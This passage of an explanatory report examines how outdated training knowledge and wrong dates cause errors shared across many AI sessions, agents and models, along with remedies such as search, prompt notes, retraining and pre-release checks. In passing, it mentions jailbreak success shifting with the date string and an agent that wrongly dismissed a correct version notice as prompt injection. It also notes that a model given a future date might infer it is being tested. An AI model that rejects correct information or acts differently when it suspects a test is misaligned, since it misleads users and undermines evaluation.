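The term Np(1 − p) would be the whole variance if sessions failed independently. The rest of the variance comes from correlation between pairs of sessions, and a million sessions form so many pairs that even a tiny correlation can increase the variance substantially. The table assumes a million sessions and an error rate of 1%, so the average number of errors is 10,000 in every row.

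| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 100 |
| 0.0001 | About 1,000 |
| 0.01 | About 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 31,000 |
| 1 | About 99,500 |

Since the number of errors can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 31,000 around an average of 10,000 means that most days have few errors and a few days have very many. For example, the figures fit a model that makes no errors on ten days out of eleven and fails in 10.9% of sessions on the eleventh, which gives about 109,000 errors that day.

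If every error does the same harm, correlation doesn't change the average total harm. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, a help desk that can correct 10,000 wrong answers a day would leave 99,000 uncorrected if 109,000 came in on one day.

Sessions can make correlated errors without influencing each other, because the correlation comes from what they share. It therefore depends on which sessions are counted. Suppose a tax rule changes overnight, users ask about it in 1,000 of the next day's million sessions, and 800 of them get the old rule. The day's total number of errors rises by only about 8%, but 80% of the people who asked about the rule got a wrong answer.

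### Three patterns over time

Outdated knowledge and changing dates produce different patterns of errors.

| | Step | Slow rise | Daily redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An event or a new law | Many small changes since the cutoff | A new date string |
| What sessions share | Weights that lack one fact | Weights that are getting older | The date in the prompt |
| Who is affected | People who ask about that fact | People who ask about anything that changes | People whose software inserts the date, mostly on questions where the model is unsure |
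| When it ends | When search, the prompt or a newer model supplies the fact | When users move to a newer model | At the next change of date, which affects other questions |

A step can reach the users of several companies at once, because no model trained before the event has the fact in its weights.

A slow rise is the sum of many small steps. If a share c of the facts in some field changes each year, the share that is out of date after t years is

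outdated share = 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

If, hypothetically, 5% of the facts in that field went out of date each year, just under 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's facts in the field would have been out of date at its release and about 7% at its retirement. This rise would have affected everyone who used the model at the same time.

The daily change of date mostly affects which questions the model gets wrong, and has much less effect on how many it gets wrong. Sessions that ask the same borderline question could all switch to a wrong answer on the same day. However, the two studies of date strings removed or fixed the randomness in word choice, so they don't show how strongly ordinary sessions would tend to switch together. Different models do not seem to switch together, since *Dating the Model* found no dates that helped or hurt models in general.

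Changing the date can also affect safety. Zahran and colleagues collected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B. When they switched to another recent date, 15% to 32% of the jailbreaks failed.

### Asking the same model again

A user who doubts an answer can repeat the question in a new chat. This can catch a random slip, which a second session is unlikely to repeat, but it is a weak check on outdated knowledge. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rule has changed since the model's cutoff. The model will give the old rule whether or not the rule has changed, so after five matching answers the chance that the answer is outdated is still 5%.

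In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 questions that asked for numerical estimates, then averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. Averaging 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies had erred independently, with no shared tendency to guess too high or too low on a question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

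The correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.906. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent answers that would be equally useful:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r] = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

Thirty copies therefore gave little more information than one. By the same formula, a million sessions with a correlation of 0.1 give only as much information as ten independent ones.

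In a further test, the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own. After three rounds, the answers were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared on each question had not changed. A user who took the growing agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. These were fairly small models making rough estimates, so the exact figures may not apply to large assistants answering questions about current rules.

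### Errors shared by different models

Asking a model from another company should be a better check, but different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

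Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which is a problem for anyone who checks one leading model against another.

Other tests give similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that together they were worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

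Models may make the same error because a question contains a tempting wrong option or because the answer key is wrong, so shared errors don't prove that the models learned the same outdated facts. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between different models. They could not identify its cause, but removing questions with suspect answers made little difference.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a common worry that an accurate shared algorithm improves decisions in normal conditions but can make them dramatically worse after an unexpected shock. For a language model, an election or a new law can be such a shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture carries risks even without a shock. As *Monoculture Robust Learning*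 (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Sharing only part of a system can have a similar effect. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained separately on the same data seemed to give bad outcomes to the same people more often. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Even when the employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

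### Do similar cutoffs contribute?

If an event happens after two models' cutoffs, neither model has it in its weights, so similar cutoffs must be one reason models lack information about the same recent events. Even so, one model may decline to answer while the other gives the old fact.

The cutoff seems to matter less for older facts. Kim and colleagues don't include it among the factors they report in their main analysis, and they used exam questions whose answers mostly don't change from year to year.

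Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to write a version number beside each outside library (ready-made code that a program uses). The models' cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2026, but they chose very similar versions. For NumPy, a popular library for calculations, 43% of the versions they gave were 1.24.3.

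The ten models favored versions 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs. This 22-month range is almost the same as the 21 months between the earliest and latest cutoffs. That is what would happen if all the models preferred releases from around the middle of 2023, whatever their cutoffs were. The match is only suggestive, and the researchers got the earliest and latest cutoffs by asking the models, which is unreliable.

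If this explanation is right, a second model with a later cutoff may repeat the first one's outdated answer, because both learned from the same old pages. Researchers could test this by choosing facts that changed on known dates and comparing pairs of models trained before each change with pairs trained after it.

### Agents that use old software

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by editing files or running commands. An agent may write an outdated answer straight into a company's software, whereas an outdated answer in a chat has no effect until someone acts on it.

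Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task asked for a feature and let the agent choose any libraries it needed. The researchers counted a choice as stale if it did not lead to the latest release.

| Where the agent declared the software | Claude Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
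|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All six systems tested | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions automates jobs such as testing code. It has no command that looks up the newest version of a component, so both agents relied on memory. For example, they wrote version 4 of one common component when the latest was 7.0.1. For Python, the agents mostly used an installation command that fetches the newest release, and none of their Python runs were stale.

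Claude Opus 5.5 had 14 stale runs in each of three rounds of the same tasks, with 48 or 49 runs per round. If every run had an independent 29% chance of being stale, the count would typically vary by about three from round to round. The steady count suggests that the same tasks failed each time, as all ten GitHub Actions tasks did.

In some runs, the agents chose an older version on purpose because the newest release would not work with the rest of the project. But old versions can have known security flaws. Wang and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for version numbers, 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one library version with a publicly known vulnerability. In most of these cases, the vulnerability was already public before the model's cutoff. If thousands of projects use the same vulnerable version, an attacker can try the same method on all of them.

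Agents and coding assistants also use obsolete library functions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites tests on eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of the calls that models wrote were to deprecated functions, which a library's developers advise against using. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a model without extra help passed 30.5% of tasks when deprecated functions counted as correct and 22.0% when they did not. So more than a quarter of its working programs depended on functions that could stop working in a later release.

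Outdated knowledge can also make an agent reject correct information. In Sharma and colleagues' study, when a checking tool told DeepSeek to use a newer release, the model suspected a prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs. In one run, it concluded that version 7 did not exist. Claude Opus 5.5 did not express this suspicion, probably because the software running it identified the message's source and told the model to trust it.

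### Searches, deadlines and expired records

An agent with the wrong date could search for the wrong year. If it assumes the year is 2025 and searches for "2025 tax rates" in 2026, it will find accurate pages about 2025 that seem to confirm its assumption. This is plausible, but none of the studies cited here documents it.

There is better evidence that agents misjudge elapsed time, which is a different problem from not knowing the date. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven. An agent that makes this mistake may skip useful work because it expects to run out of time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated job offers under a real-time limit. Some knew only the total time allowed, and giving agents explicit information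 about time changed the outcomes. This suggests that agents often fail to track time by themselves and could miss deadlines as a result.

Agents may also reuse information that has gone out of date during a task. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to use a tool often did not fit the time that had passed. *AgentTime* (2026) describes a test in which agents still misjudged whether to fetch fresh data even when they had timestamps.

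If an agent that manages records assumes a date that is too early, as models that aren't told the date tend to do, it will treat expired permits as valid and may reject new documents as postdated. If it assumes a date that is too late, for example because a server's clock is wrong, it may delete records that the company still has to keep. A wrong clock would be more dangerous here than old training data, and every session on that server could make the same deletion.

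None of these studies traces a destructive action by many sessions to a date. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because software often doesn't save the date it puts in a prompt, and a company that lost records might not think to check the date.

### What makes sessions differ, and what makes shared errors easier to fix

Sessions that look up current information can avoid an error that the model would make from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the main Java registry in 24 of its 30 Maven runs, while DeepSeek did so in 14, which probably explains much of the difference in how many of their runs were stale. Searching can also create a shared error. Two DeepSeek runs used a search index that was out of date, and any other agent using it would have received the same old versions.

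Using several models helps too, though usually only a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture was significantly better than the best single model's team. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested models on the card game Hanabi, a group of different Claude models all misread a teammate at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, even though the mixed group's members were individually less accurate.

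Varied prompts seem to help less than search. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy its own instructions, the estimates improved, but not significantly after they corrected for the number of statistical tests. More randomness in word choice changed the error by about 1% at most. Real users' prompts vary much more than those in the experiment, and some include the document that the model lacks.

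A shared error is also easier to find. If a question gets a wrong answer in a share h of sessions, the chance that a tester sees the error at least once in k tries is

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

A tester who runs two sessions has a 96% chance of finding an error that occurs in 80% of sessions. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs in 1% of sessions, the tester has to run almost 300. In both cases, the tester has to ask about the right subject, which is much easier after a publicized election than after a small change to a tax rule.

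Once someone finds a shared error, a single correction to the prompt can reach every new session, as Anthropic's sentence about the 2024 election did in its own apps. But the correction doesn't change files that agents have already written, so someone still has to find and update the old version numbers in them.

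## Reducing errors caused by old knowledge and wrong dates

Web search can supply a fact from this morning, but only if the model searches for information from the right period and accepts the results. A note in the system prompt covers only the event it describes. New training updates many facts at once, but it takes months and leaves some old answers in place. Since a model can't look up everything, it also needs to estimate how likely a fact is to have changed.

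### How errors add up in a search

To correct an outdated answer by searching, a model has to do four things:

1. Notice that the answer may have changed.
2. Search for the right period.
3. Find a source that is correct for that period.
4. Follow the source instead of its memory.

Suppose that a model searches for 80% of the questions that depend on time, and then answers 90% of those correctly. If its memory is always out of date, it gets only 72% of all the questions right, and 28% of its answers are wrong. More generally,

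share wrong = 1 − s × a − (1 − s) × m

Here s is the share of questions for which the model searches, a is its accuracy after a search, and m is its accuracy from memory. If memory is still right for 69% of questions, the share of wrong answers falls from 28% to 14%.

If every answer from memory were wrong, raising the search rate to 95% would cut the error rate to 14.5%, while raising the accuracy after a search to 98% would cut it only to 21.6%.

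A developer can also forbid answers from memory. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to search for the product's label when asked for a dose of a children's over-the-counter medicine. If the model can't find the label, it must give no number and refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. With the figures above, such a rule would leave 8% of answers wrong and 20% of questions unanswered. The rule is worthwhile for doses, but it would make an assistant tiresome to use for most other questions.

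### Noticing that an answer may have changed

Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic tested how often its models searched the web when asked about the elections. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes more than 200 questions, each in three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

These rates are high, but the published examples all mention the 2026 midterms, which makes the need for current information obvious. A tenant who asks whether an email is enough to object to the end of a lease gives no hint that current information is needed. The test also counted only searches, so it doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

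In October, the nonprofit IFPG found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of questions on how to vote. Suppose Claude searched for 92% of those questions too, and got every other question wrong. Then the error rate after a search would still have been

(33.3% − 8%) / 92% ≈ 27.5%

The two tests used different questions and perhaps different models, so this is only a rough sign that the later steps often fail.

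Judging how quickly an answer changes is harder when the subject isn't an election. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. Given no examples, six open models chose the right class for only 29% to 40% of the questions and came within one class for 60% to 76%.

Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. It raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 40% to 52% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 35% to 3%. The labels are also imperfect, because another language model wrote them and human judges agreed with them only 76% of the time. The answers to more than a quarter of the questions had no fixed rate of change. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change every hour during the Games and then stays the same until the next Games.

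A chatbot with search turned on can still give an outdated answer if it doesn't search. In September 2026, journalist Amanda Caswell ran a small test for the Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions with search turned on. Claude named the iPhone 17 series as the newest, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

When asked for the newest flagship Claude model, the chatbot gave an outdated answer that closely resembles the product description in Anthropic's system prompt. The model may not have searched because its prompt already contained an answer. Five questions are too few to establish how often this happens or which chatbot is best.

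A prompt can tell the model when to search. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 tells it to search for current events without asking permission, and to be especially careful to do so for deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. Its examples do not include changes to tax rates and filing deadlines.

### Searching for the right year

Users of Cursor, a programming tool, have seen its agent add an old year to its searches. In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), a user reports that in 2025 the agent searched for "Cursor IDE best practices 2024", and that it consistently made this mistake unless the user supplied the date. *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* describes a similar search with a later model. These are individual complaints, but they include the actual search queries.

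Supplying the date doesn't always solve the problem. The developers of chat-ui, Hugging Face's open-source chat program, found that models entered old dates in a search tool's date range. According to their description of the fix, which SemanticDiff reproduces, they added the date in the format the tool expects, such as 2026-02-25, beside the human-readable version. They also told models to end any date range on today's date unless the user asked for something else, and to keep historical years for past events.

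That last instruction matters in law, where the newest source can be the wrong one. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* describes a case where the 2009 and 2023 versions of one article of China's Criminal Law lead to opposite conclusions about probation. The search agents it compared rarely mentioned a date, doing so in 97 to 227 queries. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small model on questions covering 13 versions of the law, and it included a date in 502 queries.

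The trained agent beat every other system by at least 57.7% on the paper's measure of temporal consistency. Better queries may explain only part of the gain, because the agent also used a database that records when each provision applied. Still, the result shows that training can teach a model to use dates, and this skill remains useful after the facts the model learned become outdated.

### Finding a current source and using it

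A correctly dated search can still return a bad source. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* notes that web results often cut off the text of a statute or mix it with commentary. In the German law test, every model did worse with web search than with a dated database. Prior and colleagues therefore recommend databases with dated versions over general web search. Even with their database, models had trouble combining several old provisions that had changed at different times.

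A model may receive a current source and still not use it correctly. In one session, ChatGPT had reports of Maduro's capture but denied that it had happened. Models given revised medical guidelines often recognized a change without fully incorporating it. So a developer who checks only whether the model received the right document will miss many failures.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt includes instructions not to make overconfident claims about whether search results are valid, and to present findings evenhandedly. This suits a breaking story with few sources better than a settled rule. If the model gives an old deadline and its replacement equal weight, the user still doesn't know which one to meet.

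### Notes about major events

With a note in the system prompt, the model does not need to search. Anthropic's note on the 2024 election gives the result, the date of the inauguration and the name of the current president, Donald Trump. Anthropic instructs Claude to mention this only when it is relevant.

The note still appeared in the November 9, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), two years after the election, even though the model's reliable cutoff, the end of May 2025, was more than six months after the vote. Willison's own explanation, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), is that the model's tendency to deny that Trump was president came partly from its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to have won in 2020.

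Other notes deal with events that a model could not have learned about in training. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for almost three weeks. The prompt for Opus 5 gives the dates, explains that the events came after the model's training data, and instructs the model not to deny that the suspension happened. Willison says the note is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls.

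The same prompt also includes an instruction to refer people who need help with an eating disorder to one organization's helpline because another's has closed. This is a smaller correction, but the outdated information could do harm.

These notes are cheap to write and reach new conversations at once, but they have several limits:

- **They cover few events.** The prompts that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 six days after the 2026 midterms contain no results from that vote.
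- **They apply to one model at a time.** The Opus 4.6 prompt of November 9 does not contain the notice about the export controls.
- **They can go out of date.** The statement that Trump took office on January 20, 2025 will stay true, but the statement that he is the current president won't. The notice about the export controls is better in this respect, since it gives dates and tells the model to check for newer information.
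- **They don't reach every session.** Developers who use the API must write their own, and Sonnet 4.5's prompt warns that Claude may forget its instructions in a long conversation.

Length also limits the use of such notes. The election note has about 75 words, so a hundred like it would add 7,500 words to every conversation, and most users would never need them. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that elections accounted for only slightly more than 1% of Claude's use even in the weeks before the American vote. Irrelevant text of about this length can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions, as the experiment with made-up words showed.

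A note can tell the model where its knowledge ends instead of describing an event. When France called an early election in 2024, Claude's training data, which ended in April, did not include the new date. Anthropic responded by putting the cutoff in the system prompt and in a banner that appears with election questions. It reports that this helped users, and shows one answer from before the change and one from after. But the two answers come from different models, so comparing them can't show how much the note contributed.

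### New training and edits to single facts

Developers can also change the weights, which would help even in sessions without search or a system prompt.

| Method | What the developer does | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model on newer text | A full training run, and new tests by every customer | Old pages still outnumber new ones |
| Continued training | Trains the existing model further on newer text | A shorter run, plus tests for lost skills | It can damage what the model already knew |
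| Editing | Changes a small part of the weights to alter one fact | Little for each fact | Connected facts can stay as they were |

Frequent retraining helps less than its cost might suggest, because of the delay before each release. If all users switch to each new model as soon as it appears, then

average age of knowledge = delay before release + ½ × time between releases

With a four-month delay between cutoff and release and one release a year, the newest model's knowledge is ten months old on average. Two releases a year would double the number of training runs but lower the average age only to seven months. In a field where 5% of facts change each year, the share of outdated facts would fall from about 4.2% to 2.9%.

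A newer cutoff doesn't guarantee newer answers. RedPajama, for example, reflected the 2019 version of Wikipedia. To change a particular answer through retraining, a developer may have to remove old copies of a page from the training data or repeat the new one.

The results of continued training depend heavily on the choice of examples. When researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers from 2022, it gave newer answers more often. Its best score for any year hardly changed, so this short training caused little forgetting that the test could detect. The test would not have detected damage to other skills, such as programming.

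To edit a fact, a developer takes a statement such as "The chancellor of Germany is" and searches for a small change to the weights that makes the new name the most probable next word without changing answers to unrelated prompts. But the model may have learned related facts separately, so it could give the new chancellor's name and then describe the old government's policies. Edits to the current year had a similar flaw. Editing the year a model stated barely moved the year at which its verbs switched tense, and vice versa.

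Side effects can also add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that each edit damages one in 10,000 unrelated facts. The share damaged after 1,000 edits would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A law firm that needs thousands of current provisions is therefore better served by a database, where changing one entry leaves the others alone.

### Telling a model to forget recent events

Researchers who test forecasts on past events want the opposite of an update. They need the model to ignore what happened after a certain date, and the simplest method is to state an earlier cutoff in the prompt. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested how well this works on three kinds of question:

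- **Direct facts**, such as who was president in 2022.
- **Word meanings**, such as what "TikTok" meant around 2010, before the app existed.
- **Effects of later events**, such as the year of the Tokyo Olympics. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should answer 2020, because it can't know that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021.

They tried two prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. For direct facts and effects, each question had two possible answers, and the prompt succeeded if the model switched to the earlier one. The prompts worked for about 82.5% of direct facts and 70.0% of word meanings, but only 19.2% of effects. Choosing between the two answers at random would have scored about 50%, so the models' answers were clearly still influenced by outcomes that the prompts were meant to exclude.

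The figure for word meanings is based on a lenient standard. An answer counted as a success if it moved closer to the old meaning, even if it still partly described the new one.

Models that reason before they answer did much better on the third kind. The table averages the results for the two prompts.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Direct facts | Word meanings | Effects of later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
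| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 84% | 67% | 71% |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 89% | 59% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 79% | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | No | 86% | 72% | 17% |

A follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tried two prompts based on recalling information. On three models, these prompts worked better than asking for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, and helped most with the effects of later events. Using the two in sequence gave the best results on a new test with a range of cutoffs.

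This is encouraging, but a forecasting test needs near-perfect separation. Even DeepSeek-R1 revealed the later outcome in more than a quarter of these cases. A researcher who asked it in this way to forecast travel in 2020 could mistake its knowledge of the pandemic for forecasting skill.

The results suggest that prompts in general can change what a model states when someone asks directly, but have less effect on knowledge that shapes an answer indirectly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found a similar pattern in a small OLMo 2 model, where a prompt usually changed the stated year but seldom the verb tense. A prompt can also get a model to hold back a fact, but stating a later cutoff can't add facts the model never learned.

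### How likely a fact is to have changed

When a model can't search, it can still estimate the chance that its answer is out of date. If a fact changes at random moments, on average once every T years, then

chance of a change after t years = 1 − e^(−t/T)

A fact that changes every four years on average has a 31% chance of having changed after 18 months.

| Average time between changes | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
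|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 4 years | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 years | 2% | 7% | 14% |

The models that Piryani and colleagues tested often misjudged how quickly answers change, and even a modest mistake can badly skew a model's estimate of whether an answer is out of date. If an answer changes once a year on average but the model expects a change every four years, it would put the chance of a change within 18 months at 31% instead of 78%.

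The model also has to measure the time t from the last point at which it had good information on the subject, which can be long before its reported cutoff. For Llama 3.3's knowledge of financial figures, that point is around mid-2021.

The formula is misleading for facts that change on a schedule. Suppose a government sets a new tax threshold every January 1. If a model learned the threshold in early January and a user asks about it 11 months later, the formula gives a 60% chance that it has changed, but the old figure is almost certainly still right. If the model learned it in mid-December and the user asks a month later, the formula gives only 8%, but the figure has almost certainly changed.

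For these facts, the model should check whether a scheduled date has passed, which requires knowing today's date. It should still allow for unscheduled changes, such as the US law that raised the standard deduction in mid-2025.

A well-calibrated model would become less confident as time passed. Existing tests come close to measuring this, but they vary something other than the current date. The test with financial questions, for example, varied the date of the fact.

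A direct test would be to ask a model the same question with the current date set at different points from one month to three years after its cutoff, and compare its stated confidence with how often the answer actually changes. Its confidence in an officeholder's name should fall gradually as the date gets later, while its confidence in a chemical symbol should stay the same.

### When a warning is worth giving

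If a model warned users every time instead of making this estimate, most of the warnings would be needless. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers 18 months after its cutoff. Of these, 900 concern facts that change every 50 years on average, and 100 concern facts that change every four years on average. About 58 of the answers would be out of date.

| Policy | Warnings | Needless warnings | Outdated answers without a warning |
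|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Warn about fast-changing facts | 100 | 69 | 27 |
| Always warn | 1,000 | 942 | 0 |

People who see the same warning on every answer may stop reading it, so the last policy may protect fewer users than the table suggests. Warning only about fast-changing facts removes more than 90% of the needless warnings but misses almost half of the outdated answers.

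The stakes should also affect the choice. If the user would act on a warning, it is worth giving when

chance that the answer is outdated × loss from acting on it > cost of checking

In the standard deduction example, the outdated figure cost a single worker $165. If checking takes $5 worth of time, a warning makes sense whenever the chance of a change is above about 3%. For a film's release year, even a 10% chance may not justify a warning.

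Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 leaves much of this judgment to the model. It tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, to keep disclaimers brief, and to warn the user wherever its knowledge could be superseded. Read literally, the last instruction covers almost every fact about the world.

### Checks before release

Developers can look for many of these errors before users encounter them. Some checks are in use, while others exist only in research or as proposals.

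| Check | What it can find | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions before elections | Missing searches | Anthropic uses it |
| Fixed questions after a legal change | Old rules applied to new events, and the reverse | Researchers have built such tests; proposed as a routine check |
| Runs with future dates | Refusals, true dates treated as fiction, searches for the wrong year | Researchers have used it; proposed for releases |
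| Gradual rollout of a new model or prompt | Faults that appear only in real use | Common for software in general |
| Replay with tomorrow's date | Answers that will change overnight | Proposed |

Anthropic's election tests show both the value and the limits of fixed questions. Anthropic tested Claude before votes in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union in 2024, and its 2026 questions measured how often the models searched. Another set of 600 prompts checks whether Claude refuses to help with election misuse and agrees to help with legitimate work, but a model could get a perfect score on that set and still give voters an outdated deadline.

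Testing whether a model handles a change in the law correctly takes at least three questions per topic: one about an event before the new rule took effect, one about an event after it, and one that gives no date. A model that always applies the newest rule would pass the second and fail the first. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) builds a test around changes in the law because the earlier tests it reviews treat change as facts drifting over time and overlook old rules that remain correct for their own period.

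The questions also need upkeep. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes a way to refresh old answers automatically. A language model picks out the questions whose answers can change, and a second system looks up the latest facts on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. The first step missed no time-sensitive questions and had 90% accuracy in a human check. But the second step depends on search, so it could copy outdated information from a web page into the answer key. For legal deadlines, a person should confirm each new answer.

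Developers can test how a model will behave after a year or two in service by running it with future dates. They might use dates six, 12 and 24 months after release, along with New Year's Day and February 29, 2028. Even a test with the correct date at release would have revealed that Gemini 3 treated that date as fictional.

Small tests can mislead because switching between two ordinary dates already flips about 6.6% of answers. If a future date made another 5% of answers wrong, a developer would need about 360 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

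Search complicates tests that give a model a future date, because the web has no pages from the future. A model that is given a date in 2028 but finds nothing newer than 2026 might reasonably infer that it is probably being tested. The developer can turn search off or supply invented pages with suitable dates. The developer can also run last year's model with today's date and the real web to see how a similar model handles being out of date.

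In a gradual rollout, a company gives a new model or prompt to a small share of users first and watches for problems. A new date isn't normally introduced this way, because all software using the same clock switches to it at midnight. A provider could instead rerun a sample of the day's questions in the evening with the next day's date, without showing anyone the answers. A few percent of the answers would differ on any ordinary night, so the provider should look for changes that mostly go in one direction, such as a sudden rise in refusals.
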